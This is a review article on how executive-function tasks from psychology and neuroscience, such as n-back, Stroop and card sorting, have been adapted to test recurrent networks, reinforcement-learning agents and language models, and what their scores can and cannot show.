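# Executive-function tasks from neuroscience as tests of AI systems

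## Executive functions and the laboratory tasks that test them

Executive functions are the mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal. People rely on them to keep a phone number in mind while they look for a pen, to stop themselves sending an angry email, and to give up a method that has stopped working. Psychologists measure these processes with short laboratory tasks, such as repeating digits backwards or naming the colour of the ink a word is printed in while ignoring the word. Neuroscientists adopted many of the same tasks to study the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain. Since about 2018, AI researchers have given versions of them to trained neural networks, and later to the language models behind chatbots. What a model's score means depends a good deal on what the task demands of a person, and on which of those demands remain in the version given to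 the model.

### Three functions that overlap

In *Executive Functions*, Diamond (2013) describes a family of top-down processes, in which goals steer behaviour rather than whatever is in view. People need these processes when acting on habit or instinct would be wrong or not enough. She reports general agreement on three core functions. Working memory is holding information for a short time (maintenance) and changing or using it (manipulation). Inhibition is holding back a habitual response or ignoring distracting information. Cognitive flexibility is adjusting to new demands, for instance by following a different rule or attending to a different aspect of the same thing. Diamond treats reasoning, problem solving and planning as higher-order functions that depend on these three.

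Diamond uses "working memory" only for tasks that involve manipulating information and calls merely holding it "short-term memory", so by her definition repeating digits in their original order does not test working memory. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), which gives such tasks to language models, uses "working memory" for both.

The obvious way to find out whether the three are really different abilities is to give many people many tests and see which scores correlate. Researchers had done this before 2000 and had found only weak correlations between executive tests, usually .40 or less. These results are hard to interpret because two tests of the same ability could still correlate poorly. A colour-naming test also depends on colour vision and speech, for example, and some executive tests give unstable scores from one occasion to the next.

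Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, call this mixing of abilities the task impurity problem. To get around it, they gave 137 undergraduates nine tasks, three for each of three functions: shifting between mental sets, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a dominant response. They then used confirmatory factor analysis to estimate one underlying factor for each function, based only on what its three tasks had in common, and the correlations between the factors. A correlation of 1 would mean that two functions were the same ability, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The functions turned out to be correlated but separable. The estimates ran from .42, for shifting and inhibition, to .63, for updating and inhibition, and none of the 95% confidence intervals reached 1. A model with three correlated factors also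 fitted the data significantly better than a model that assumed a single ability or one that assumed three unrelated abilities.

The estimates are imprecise, though. The interval for updating and inhibition runs from .30 to .96, and everyone in the sample was a student. *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr and colleagues, 2018) reviewed later factor analyses covering 46 samples and 9,756 people. It found that the model researchers most often accepted depended on age, with only one or two factors for preschool children. Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues (2023) caution that the three factors may partly reflect procedures the usual tasks share rather than general abilities. The division describes adult performance reasonably well, but whether it holds in AI models is a separate question.

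Treating any one test as a measure of any one function is less safe. Of the factors Miyake and colleagues tested, shifting was the one that predicted errors in card sorting, as most psychologists would have guessed. But the standardised coefficient was only .38, so shifting leaves roughly 85% of the variation between students unexplained. They also complain that many popular executive tests have weak construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Researchers had often accepted a test because at least some patients with frontal damage did badly on it.

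### How the tasks became tests of the prefrontal cortex

This kind of validation goes back to work on monkeys. *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023) describes the delayed-response task, in which a monkey watches an experimenter put a reward in one of two wells and cover both with identical plates. An opaque screen then hides the wells for a few seconds, usually five to ten. When the screen rises, the monkey chooses a plate to move. Nothing in view shows which well holds the reward, so the monkey has to remember. Monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part, choose at chance. They have no deficit when there is no delay, which suggests that they can see the reward and reach for it but have trouble holding or using the remembered location. Jacobsen first reported the impairment in 1936 and, according to the review *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, explained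 it as a failure of short-term storage.

Recordings from single neurons later gave the storage idea a possible mechanism. *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* recounts that Fuster and Alexander, and separately Kubota and Niki, found prefrontal neurons that stayed active through the delay. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and her colleagues, including Shintaro Funahashi, then refined the task so that the monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a spot flashes somewhere around it, and after the delay must look to where the spot was. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* explains that the fixed gaze prevents the monkey from turning towards the answer and waiting. The many possible positions let experimenters test which location a neuron's activity tracks. The group reported in 1989 that different neurons kept firing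 for different remembered locations. Later findings have complicated this account. Levy notes that working memory can be excellent without continuous firing during the delay, and that much of the prefrontal activity seems to concern the coming action rather than the past stimulus.

In humans the evidence came from card sorting. Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, tested patients before and after surgeons removed part of the brain, often to treat epilepsy, and published the results in 1963 and 1964. Her patients had to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and were told only whether each choice was correct. The rule changed without warning after ten correct cards in a row. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reports that patients who lost dorsolateral frontal tissue completed an average of 3.3 out of six possible categories before surgery and 1.4 after it. Patients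 with orbitofrontal and temporal removals went from 5.3 to 4.9, and those with removals further back went from 4.5 to 4.6. The dorsolateral group was already doing somewhat worse before surgery, but its drop was still large, and its patients had normal intelligence scores.

But card sorting makes several demands at once. Someone who fails may be unable to drop the old rule, or may be unable to start attending to a feature that previously didn't matter. Animal researchers separated these problems using the attentional set, a readiness to respond to one feature, such as colour, and ignore others. Suppose colour decides which of two objects earns a reward. If new objects in new colours appear and colour still decides, the animal faces an intradimensional shift. If new objects appear and shape now decides, it faces an extradimensional shift, which requires a new attentional set. In a reversal,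 the objects stay the same but the previously wrong one becomes right. The review *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models* credits Dias and colleagues with bringing these distinctions into a primate version of card sorting.

In *Dissociation in prefrontal cortex of affective and attentional shifts*, Dias, Robbins and Roberts (1996) studied marmosets, small South American monkeys. Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired extradimensional shifts but not reversals, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, impaired reversals but not extradimensional shifts. The orbitofrontal result is now disputed. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* reports that in rhesus monkeys, removing orbitofrontal tissue by suction impairs reversal, but killing the neurons with a toxin that spares the nerve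 fibres passing through does not. This suggests that damage to the fibres causes the impairment. But the marmoset lesions were also made with a toxin, according to *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders*, so fibre damage does not obviously explain the original finding.

None of these tasks depends on the prefrontal cortex alone. Levy lists neurons with delay activity in premotor, parietal and temporal cortex and in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and notes that damage to the part of the basal ganglia connected with the dorsolateral cortex also impairs working memory. Response inhibition also engages a network that includes parietal regions. Miyake and colleagues point out that some patients with frontal damage pass the "frontal" tests and some with damage elsewhere fail them badly, so they prefer the word "executive". The history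 explains why these tasks have so much prestige in neuroscience, but whether a system passes or fails one does not show whether it has something like a prefrontal cortex.

### What people see, do and get scored on

Laboratories vary the details freely, but the usual human forms are these.

| Task | What the person sees or hears | What the person does | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed match-to-sample | A sample picture, a blank delay, then one or more test pictures | Says whether the test picture matches the sample, or picks the one that does | Accuracy, often at several delays |
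| Digit span | A list of digits, one at a time | Repeats them in order (forward) or in reverse (backward) | Longest list the person can repeat |
| Operation span | A sum to check, then a word to remember, several times over | Judges each sum true or false, then recalls all the words | Number of words recalled |
| n-back | A long run of letters or positions, one at a time | Responds when the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier | Hits and false alarms, or d-prime |
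| Stroop | A colour word in coloured ink, such as "green" in red | Names the ink and ignores the word | Extra time and errors when word and ink conflict |
| Flanker | A central letter or arrow with others on both sides | Responds to the central one only | Extra time and errors when the neighbours call for the other response |
| Go/no-go | Frequent "go" items and occasional "no-go" items | Presses a key for "go", does nothing for "no-go" | False alarms: presses on no-go trials |
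| Stop-signal | An item to classify on every trial and, on a minority of trials, a tone just afterwards | Classifies quickly, but withholds the response if the tone sounds | Share of stop trials with a response, or estimated time needed to stop |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Four reference cards and a deck that varies in colour, shape and number | Places each card, hears only "right" or "wrong", and infers a rule that changes without notice | Categories completed; perseverative errors |
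| Intradimensional/extradimensional shift | Two patterns that differ in two features, such as shapes and lines | Learns from feedback which pattern is correct as patterns and rules change | Errors or trials needed at each stage |
| Cued task switching | A coloured shape with a cue, such as "C" for colour or "S" for shape | Reports the feature that the cue names | Switch cost |

In the n-back task, a person who presses at every letter catches every match, so experimenters count false alarms (presses when there is no match) as well as hits. They combine the two rates into d-prime, which measures how well someone tells targets from non-targets. The formula is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who presses at the same rate for targets and non-targets scores 0. The hardest non-targets are lures, which match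 a recent item at the wrong distance. In the 2-back sequence K, T, R, K, the second K is a lure because it matches the letter three steps back.

In the Stroop and flanker tasks, psychologists compare congruent trials, where the relevant and distracting information call for the same answer, with incongruent trials, where they call for different answers. The loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent trials is called the congruency effect. Some laboratories use a neutral baseline instead of congruent trials. Miyake and colleagues used coloured asterisks, so their Stroop effect is not directly comparable with one measured against congruent words.

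Card sorting and cued switching are both flexibility tasks, but they require different things of the person. In card sorting, the person must discover from feedback that the rule has changed, which is set shifting. A perseverative error is a response that follows a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong. Healthy adults make many of these errors. In the speeded version that Miyake and colleagues used, with up to 288 cards and three seconds for each, the students averaged 32 and the best made 15. In task switching, the person knows both tasks, and a cue or a fixed order shows which to do. Medaglia, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Control in the Controllable Connectome*, used the colour and shape cues in the table and scored the median switch cost, which is how much slower people were on a trial that changed task than on one that repeated it.

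Researchers also disagree about what some of the tasks measure. Diamond acknowledges that not everyone accepts the Stroop task as a test of inhibition. She argues that operation span and n-back require so much selective and sustained attention that it would be less confusing to call them tests of executive function in general.

### Why speed, brief displays and habit matter

Healthy adults make few mistakes on most of the simpler tasks, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish one person or condition from another. The demands of executive control show up in reaction times instead. Miyake and colleagues found that students took on average 166 milliseconds longer to name the ink colour of a conflicting word than the colour of asterisks, and every student in the analysis showed some slowing. Diamond reports that adults are also slower on switch trials, however much warning they get about which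 feature will matter next. An adapted test without reaction times can measure only errors.

Young children also score better on go/no-go and similar tasks when they are made to wait before answering, according to experiments Diamond describes. The best-supported explanation is that the habitual response rises quickly and then fades, so a child who has to pause can give the slower, correct response instead. Experimenters who want to measure inhibition therefore try to prevent pausing. In the stop-signal task of Miyake and colleagues, the tone sounded 225 milliseconds before each student's typical response time, and the experimenter stepped in whenever a student began to slow down and wait for it.

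Brief displays also force the person to rely on memory and leave little time for tricks. In operation span, each word stayed on the screen for 750 milliseconds, and students had to start reading the next sum aloud as soon as it appeared, so they had hardly any time to rehearse the words. Spans are short under ordinary conditions, and de Langis and colleagues take seven digits forward and five backward as typical for adults.

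Inhibition tasks also need a habit strong enough to interfere with the correct response. The Stroop task relies on a habit built by years of schooling, since practised readers take in a word's meaning whether they want to or not. Other tasks have to build the habit during the experiment. In the stop-signal task, the students classified 48 words without tones before the first tone could occur, and go/no-go tasks make "go" the usual answer. Without such a habit, a correct response on an incongruent or no-go trial is little evidence of inhibition.

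With enough repetition, a test of executive function can become a test of a routine. Miyake and colleagues note that a task draws most heavily on executive control when it is new, and Diamond adds that people who have mastered a task often use the lateral prefrontal cortex less.

### Language models and what they can consult

Most of the recent work concerns language models, which are neural networks that continue text. Developers train a language model on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and usually train it further to follow instructions. The model answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and answers in text. This difference matters for several of the tasks above. Ink colour, for example, exists only in an image, so a Stroop test for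 a text-only model has to state the colour in words, and the resulting test may not measure the same conflict.

The context window is the text and images that a model can use while it produces an answer. In a typical test, it holds the instructions, every stimulus so far, the model's earlier answers and any feedback. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during the test, so anything it learns about a new sorting rule has to come from the context window. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw directly on earlier tokens, including those from many trials back, when it computes the next one.

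De Langis and colleagues point out that people find span tasks hard because the stimuli vanish at once, the memory of them decays and other material interferes. In a model's context window, the stimuli remain available. The nearest human equivalent would be a digit-span test in which the person keeps a printed list of the digits, so forward span would only require copying. With such a list, the n-back task would still require the person to count back the right number of places and avoid the lures, but it would not require much memory. An experimenter can restore part of the memory burden by deleting earlier trials from the context window, but the model then fails unless it has stored what it needs in some other form.

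People, like AI systems, can have information available and fail to act on it. Diamond describes 3-year-olds who sort cards by colour without a mistake and are then told that the game is now about shape. They can state the new rule but keep sorting by colour because they are still in the habit of attending to it. Tests of inhibition and flexibility can therefore be informative even when the test-taker has a complete record of the instructions, whereas such a record makes forward digit span nearly uninformative.

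Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers have trained some models, usually called reasoning models, to do this at length. This text joins the context window, so a model can use it as scratch paper. For example, it can number the letters in an n-back run, or note that the last card was wrong, which rules out colour. De Langis and colleagues suggest that such text could in theory serve as the central executive, the component of Alan Baddeley's model of human working memory that controls and coordinates the rest. Some systems discard the reasoning after each answer, so notes from one trial are not available on the next. A person in an n-back experiment has a couple of seconds per letter and no paper. A model that writes several hundred words before each response is taking a different test from a model that must answer at once, even if both see the same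 letters.

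## Networks and agents trained on laboratory tasks

A monkey in a delayed-response experiment gets no instructions. It has to learn from rewards what to do, which can take months. Artificial systems that cannot understand an explanation have to learn laboratory tasks in a similar way. Most of the systems in this section also have no context window in which to look up earlier inputs. They take in one image or signal at a time and must keep anything they will need later in their internal activity. Networks that carry their activity from one step to the next in this way are called recurrent networks. A delay between two pictures tests their memory because they cannot look back at the first picture.

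### A psychology laboratory inside a video game

Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built *Psychlab* to give artificial agents the experiments that psychologists give people. DeepMind's agents were already learning to navigate 3D games, but a good game score is hard to interpret because a player can usually win in several ways that draw on different abilities. So the team put a simulated computer monitor inside a game world. The agent stands in front of the monitor and answers by turning its gaze to a target, much as monkeys do in eye-tracking experiments. A person can play the same game with a mouse. Each correct trial earns a reward of 1, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's connections so that rewarded actions become more likely.

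Most of the eight tasks in the first release concern perception. Change detection is the closest to a standard working-memory test. An array of coloured shapes appears, vanishes for a delay and comes back, either unchanged or with one feature altered, and the player reports whether it changed. People do worse with more objects or longer delays.

Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, a 2016 agent that combined an image-processing network with a recurrent memory component. It performed at chance on change detection, even with short delays and few objects. It was also at chance at judging which way a cloud of dots was mostly moving and at tracking several identical moving circles. They conclude that UNREAL has great difficulty learning to combine information over time. That seems right, but the result doesn't show how much the agent can remember. A system with a small memory should still manage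 short delays and few objects, so UNREAL's uniformly poor results suggest that it never learned the task, even though the program began with the easiest trials and raised the difficulty only after the agent succeeded. Monkeys get more help before the dot-motion task, as trainers teach them to look at a fixation point, then at a single target, then at a target with moving dots in view. Leibo and colleagues suggest that similar stages might work for agents.

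UNREAL did learn visual search, and it found targets almost perfectly. But when a combination of features defines the target, people take longer with every item added to the display, whereas UNREAL's search time stayed the same. Accuracy alone would have made the two look alike. (Psychlab measures time in game steps, so researchers can compare these patterns but not absolute speeds.)

The perception tests also showed weaknesses in the agent's vision. UNREAL was worse than the human player at locating the gap in a small ring, even when the human saw the same coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels. It also learned more quickly to look at a large letter than at a small one. When a small target was worth 2 points and a large lure only 1, it tended to choose the lure. Leibo and colleagues think this happens because the network pools its learning signal over the whole image, so larger objects cause larger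 adjustments. They then gave the agent a crude fovea, the region of sharpest vision in the eye, by keeping more pixels from the centre of a higher-resolution image and fewer from the edges. Its scores improved on all eight levels of a laser-tag game unrelated to the psychology tasks.

These findings make memory scores harder to interpret, since an agent that sees small objects poorly may fail to compare them for that reason alone. The human comparison is also limited because it comes from one expert player, an author of the paper, although this player reproduced well-known human patterns in visual search.

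### One network, twenty tasks

Recurrent networks can do much better on delay tasks when the inputs are simpler and the training signal is richer. In 2019, a group at New York University reported that a single network of 256 recurrent units had learned 20 tasks, many of them standard in monkey research. The tasks included delayed match-to-sample and several "anti" tasks, in which the correct response is to point away from the stimulus.

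The network received stimuli through two rings of 32 input units rather than as images. Each ring represented a circular feature, such as direction of motion or position on a colour wheel, and each unit responded most strongly to stimuli near its preferred direction. The network had to withhold its response while a separate fixation input was on. Each of the 20 tasks also had its own rule input, which the experimenters switched on for trials of that task. In a delayed anti trial, for example, a stimulus appears briefly at 90 degrees, and once the fixation signal ends the network has to point in the opposite direction, to 270 degrees. The researchers counted a trial as correct only if the network had waited and then pointed within 36 degrees of the right direction.

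The researchers used supervised learning, in which the training program compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the connections to reduce the difference. This gives the network far more information than a monkey or UNREAL gets from an occasional reward. The researchers randomly mixed the 20 tasks during training, and the network learned all of them. It could hold information over delays of up to five simulated seconds.

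The researchers then measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each task. The units fell into about 15 clusters, each involved in its own subset of tasks. One cluster specialised in the anti tasks. To test whether the clusters mattered, the researchers silenced them, as a lesion would. Two of the tasks required the network to judge one feature of the stimuli and ignore the other. Silencing one group of units abolished performance on the first task but spared the second, and silencing another group did the reverse. Silencing a third group impaired every decision task the researchers checked. These results resemble the selective impairments Dias and colleagues found in marmosets, except that here the researchers could examine every connection.

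The prefrontal cortex need not be organised in the same way. The researchers trained 256 networks with different technical settings, and the number of clusters depended mainly on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. With two of the four formulas, more than 80% of the successful networks had more than five clusters, while with the other two, about 80% had just two clusters, the minimum the method could return. Units were also less specialised when networks learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects older learning. This was closer to recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control gaze, in a monkey doing similar tasks.

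The network also reused parts of tasks. The difference between its activity in the "go" task (point towards the stimulus) and the delayed go task was very similar to the difference between the anti task and the delayed anti task, as if "add a delay" were a separate component. When given the combined rule input "anti, plus delayed go, minus go", the network performed the delayed anti task well. An equivalent combination for delayed match-to-sample failed, so the reuse was only partial. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* examines the same question in the brains of two monkeys trained to switch among three related tasks.

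The 20 tasks are a weaker test of executive functions for the network than for people, because some of what makes them hard for people is missing. The rule input stayed on throughout each trial, so the network never had to remember which task it was doing. People find anti tasks difficult because a sudden stimulus draws their gaze. An untrained network has no such reflex, so any pull towards the stimulus has to come from the other tasks in its training.

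### Building a habit and then opposing it

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent in which a habit does form and does get in the way. It contains two recurrent networks with the same inputs and the same number of units. One produces a default response and the other can override it. Training maximises

expected reward − *λ* [*L*(*π*₀) + *L*(*π* | *π*₀)]

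Here *π*₀ is the default network's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action in each situation, and *π* is the policy the agent acts on. The term *L*(*π*₀) measures how complex the default policy is, *L*(*π* | *π*₀) measures how far the final policy departs from it, and *λ* sets the weight of both penalties. The agent therefore does best if the default network handles the most common behaviour with a simple policy and the second network overrides it only when the default behaviour would reduce reward.

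On the Stroop task, a cue told the agent whether to read the word or name the colour, and reading was the more practised response. The default network came to ignore the cue and the colour and always favoured the word, so the second network had to depart furthest from the default when the agent had to name the colour of a conflicting word. The agent's reaction times followed the same pattern, as human reaction times do. Given a choice between blocks of trials, it preferred those with fewer conflicts, as people do.

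Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether the agent had simply learned to be slow on conflict trials by training a version that saw only words without colours and colours without words. When this version first saw conflicting stimuli, it answered correctly on the vast majority of trials but still showed interference. They also reproduced an experiment in which people learned arbitrary colour names for shapes. At first, colour disrupted people's shape naming more than shape disrupted their colour naming, but after long practice the pattern reversed. The agent's interference showed the same reversal after 44,000 training trials.

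This is good evidence that unequal practice, together with a penalty for overriding the default, is enough to produce Stroop-like interference. It is weaker evidence that human interference arises this way, because the comparison covers the general pattern of human results but not their exact size. The agent also received word and colour as separate inputs, so it did not have to read the words.

Detour tasks create a similar conflict in physical space. An animal sees food behind a transparent barrier and has to move away from it to reach it. Comparative psychologists treat this as a test of inhibition, because the animal must resist its natural tendency to go straight for the food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual arena with 900 tasks modelled on animal experiments, including tests of obstacles, delayed gratification and working memory.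 An agent can work from a first-person view of the arena, and people can play the same tasks.

The detour tasks were hard for early agents. In a 2019 competition whose entrants did not know the tests in advance, the best entry solved 12 of 36. In *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, Lehuger and Crosby (2021) trained an agent specifically for these tasks. It first practised in 40 easy arenas, where it learned to head for food, among other things. It then practised in 18 mazes of increasing difficulty with transparent walls. They also gave it a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching views it had failed to predict. After training, the agent solved 93.6% of the practice mazes but only 46.2% of the detour tests, some of which had opaque or half-height walls that it had not seen in training.

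The drop suggests that much of what the agent learned was specific to its practice mazes. In preliminary runs, an agent without the bonus could not complete the maze training at all, so at least part of the difficulty was exploration, or finding a route in the first place. An agent that fails a detour test may be unable to stop itself heading for the food, or it may never have discovered a way round, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

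### From training to instruction

People had to design the tasks for each of these projects. Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, automated this step. A program builds the tasks in their dataset, COG, from eight basic operations. For a delayed comparison, it can chain together "select the object in view", "select the last circle", "get the colour of each" and "check whether they are equal". It then turns this chain into an English instruction and a sequence of images. The program chooses the answer first and works backwards to images that fit, which keeps the answers balanced so that a network gains little by guessing the most common one. COG's 44 task types yield more than two trillion specific tasks.

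Yang and colleagues trained a network that reads the instruction and then views the images one by one. Their best version reached 93.7% accuracy on the standard setting of four images with at most one distractor each. Accuracy fell substantially with more distractors, and when there were many, it also fell as the network had to remember things for longer. Doubling the number of images had no clear effect. The network's main weakness seems to have been keeping the right objects in memory while filtering out the others, an ability close to what psychologists call working memory under interference.

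Yang and colleagues also used the dataset to test how far training carries over to new instructions. They left out one task type at a time, trained the network on the other 43, and gave it written instructions for the missing one. Average accuracy was 85.4% on the omitted tasks, compared with 95.7% on trained tasks and 26.7% for guessing. These figures use the best of ten networks for each task, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The omitted tasks used the same eight operations as the trained ones, but the network could follow instructions for many combinations it had not practised.

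Success after training shows that a system's design and learning method were sufficient for that task, but the skill may not extend any further, as the detour agent's test score illustrates. If a system succeeds from instructions alone, and the task was not in its training data, it must already have had the necessary ability and been able to apply it to a new case.

Trained and instructed models may also fail for different reasons. UNREAL may have failed change detection because it never learned what earned the reward, while a model given only instructions may have misunderstood them. Researchers can rule out such a misunderstanding by training a network directly on the task, as some have done with small language-model-style networks on n-back. Training also lets the experimenter decide which habit is stronger, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with word reading. A Stroop test of a ready-made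 vision-language model depends on its training data having already created that habit.

People usually hear the rules of a task and finish the experiment within about an hour, while monkeys and trained agents practise for far longer. Leibo and colleagues therefore consider monkeys the closer match for their agents. They warn that prolonged training may involve slow forms of learning, such as habit formation, that play no part when people do the task. A heavily trained agent may therefore be relying more on routine than on executive control.

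Lei, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *IWISDM*, defined tasks entirely through instructions. Their generator extends the COG approach to rendered 3D objects such as cars, planes and desks. An operation called Switch makes one comparison depend on the result of another. For instance, the model must compare objects 2 and 3 if objects 1 and 3 belong to the same category, but must compare objects 2 and 4 if they don't. The generator can also produce n-back and delayed match-to-sample tasks and insert blank delay frames.

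GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-1.0, Claude-3 and two smaller open models, InternLM-XComposer2 and MMICL, were tested between January and April 2024 without training on the tasks. Six people answered samples from the same three levels of difficulty and got between 78% and 98% right. GPT-4V was generally the best model, but the differences among the models were small compared with the gap between the models and the people. The models recognised object categories well in single images, so poor object recognition does not explain that gap. Almost all the models did worst on questions about location.

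Adding delay frames made little difference to GPT-4V, InternLM-XComposer2 and MMICL, the three models tested for this effect. That is unsurprising, because the earlier images were still in the context window, and the human participants could also see the images alongside the instructions. Lei and colleagues list inhibition, working memory, attentional set and task switching among the functions their tasks engage, but they did not measure a switch cost or a congruency effect. Their scores are better read as a test of following complicated instructions about several images. The models also had to answer within five to eight tokens, too few for a chain of thought, so the results are weak evidence of how later models would do if they could reason before answering.

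## The n-back task: memory limit or misunderstood instruction

A language model doing the n-back task has every letter in its context window and no time limit. Its score still tends to fall as *n* rises, much as a person's does, and researchers disagree about why.

### A capacity of three

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave the task to gpt-3.5-turbo in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*. The letters appeared one at a time, and the model had to answer "m" for a match and "-" otherwise. Each block had 24 letters, 8 of which were matches. The model did 50 blocks each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back.

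The main measure was d-prime. Suppose a model answers "m" to 6 of the 8 targets in a block and to 4 of the 16 non-targets. Its hit rate is 0.75 and its false-alarm rate is 0.25. On the normal curve, *z*(0.75) is about 0.674 and *z*(0.25) is about −0.674, so *d′* = 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35. This model gets 18 of the 24 trials right, or 75%. But a model that answered "-" every time would get 67% without comparing any letters, and it would earn no credit under d-prime.

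Gong and colleagues proposed that a model's working memory capacity is the value of *n* at which its d-prime drops to around 1. ChatGPT's d-prime fell steeply from 1-back to 3-back, where it was around 1, so they put its capacity at about 3. Human performance also typically drops markedly at 3-back. They concluded that the two limits are strikingly similar and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be partly alike.

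Several variations gave the same pattern. Surrounding each letter with three to six random symbols, so that the model could not simply match the whole input, lowered its scores significantly. The decline persisted when the model received feedback after each trial and when it was asked to explain its answers. The explanations are a weaker test than they seem, because the prompt asked for them after the "m" or "-". The model had already answered by then, so its reasoning could help only with later letters.

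In the spatial version, the model received a 3 × 3 grid made of text characters, with an X in one cell, and had to report whether the X was in the same cell *n* grids earlier. Scores were lower than with letters and again fell as *n* rose. They improved on larger grids, which is surprising if memory is the limit, since larger grids have more positions to remember. Gong and colleagues suspected that positions interfere less with one another on a larger grid.

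GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost, so they never found its limit. Six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) all scored very low, with little difference between them.

Inferring a capacity limit from these scores is a large step. Gong and colleagues chose the cutoff of 1 to suit the difficulty of the task, and a different cutoff would give a different capacity. More importantly, almost anything that makes 3-back harder than 1-back would make scores fall as n increases, including a poor grasp of the instructions.

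Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, found that larger models still had significant trouble, especially under complex conditions, and that different prompts had quite different effects. The models also struggled to find a good strategy unless people corrected the prompts by hand. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in planning and search. But if rewording the prompt changes the score, the score reflects more than memory capacity.

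### Correct answers to the wrong task

In a 2-back task, a model must say whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. For the sequence B B K B K, the correct answers for positions 3 to 5 are "no match", "match", "match". A model that instead compares each letter with the one just before it answers "no match" all three times. It scores one out of three, even though it has forgotten nothing and has done the 1-back task correctly.

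An experimenter can check whether a model is doing the wrong *n*-back task by scoring its answers against other values of *n*. If the model does poorly on a 2-back task but its answers are almost perfect for 1-back, it has misread the instruction or failed to follow it. If its answers fit no value of *n* well, it is more likely to have lost or confused information.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) ran this check on the letter sequences from Gong and colleagues. A plain "match" or "no match" is often correct under two different rules, so Hu and Lewis had the models name the letters they were comparing, as in "k and a are different". Each test began with instructions and a complete worked example of 24 letters. The main score was retrieval accuracy, the share of trials on which the model named the right earlier letter.

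| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B Chat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

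Hu and Lewis sorted the models into three tiers. Four models failed almost completely beyond 1-back, two were in the middle, and two did well. They then studied one open model from each tier more closely. For each test, they prepared complete sets of answers that would be correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and measured the probability the model assigned to each set.

Qwen 1.5 14B, a bottom-tier model, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers even after 2-back instructions and a worked example. Its answers fitted 1-back almost perfectly throughout the block. Gemma 2 27B favoured 1-back when given only the instructions, but switched to 2-back after the worked example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured 2-back from the instructions alone.

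The middle tier matters most for the original claim because it includes GPT-3.5. Gemma 2 27B started a 2-back block by doing 2-back, but about halfway through, 1-back answers became more common than 2-back ones. In 3-back, it shifted towards 2-back sooner. Averaged over a block, this drift produces an intermediate score, as a partly overloaded memory would.

Hu and Lewis tested whether the model's own mistakes caused the drift. They wrote the first part of its answer history and filled it with 1-back answers. The more of these the history contained, the more often Gemma gave 1-back answers afterward, despite the 2-back instructions. A history of correct answers did much less to keep it on the right task. The effect of the wrong answers makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since a few in a row form a pattern. Hu and Lewis report that GPT-3.5 drifts too, but they present trial-by-trial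 results only for Gemma, so the evidence about GPT-3.5 is weaker.

The researchers also tried something closer to the practice that human participants get. The model worked through four-letter sequences, with corrections, until it got two in a row right or had failed ten times. Qwen 1.5 14B never got two in a row right on 2-back or 3-back, which is hard to attribute to a memory limit when the sequences are so short. Practice did not help every model. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 99% on 2-back but fell from 93% to 62% on 3-back, so even the best model's score depended heavily on how the researchers introduced the task.

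When Hu and Lewis told the models to recite the last few letters before each comparison, accuracy rose significantly, even in the bottom tier. This additional result is harder to interpret, because the new format may have made the task clearer, but it also gave the models written notes, which could have relieved a real memory problem. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different task, because people would not have time to recite the letters.

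### The best model from 1-back to 10-back

Llama 3.1 70B understood 2-back and 3-back, so Hu and Lewis raised *n* further. Its accuracy at retrieving the letter from *n* steps back fell gradually, to 75% at 8-back, 66% at 9-back and 57% at 10-back. Its "identical" and "different" judgements were 83%, 78% and 72% accurate at the same three levels. At 10-back, the judgement score was not much better than the 67% a model would get by always answering "different", but the retrieval score was far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 consonants.

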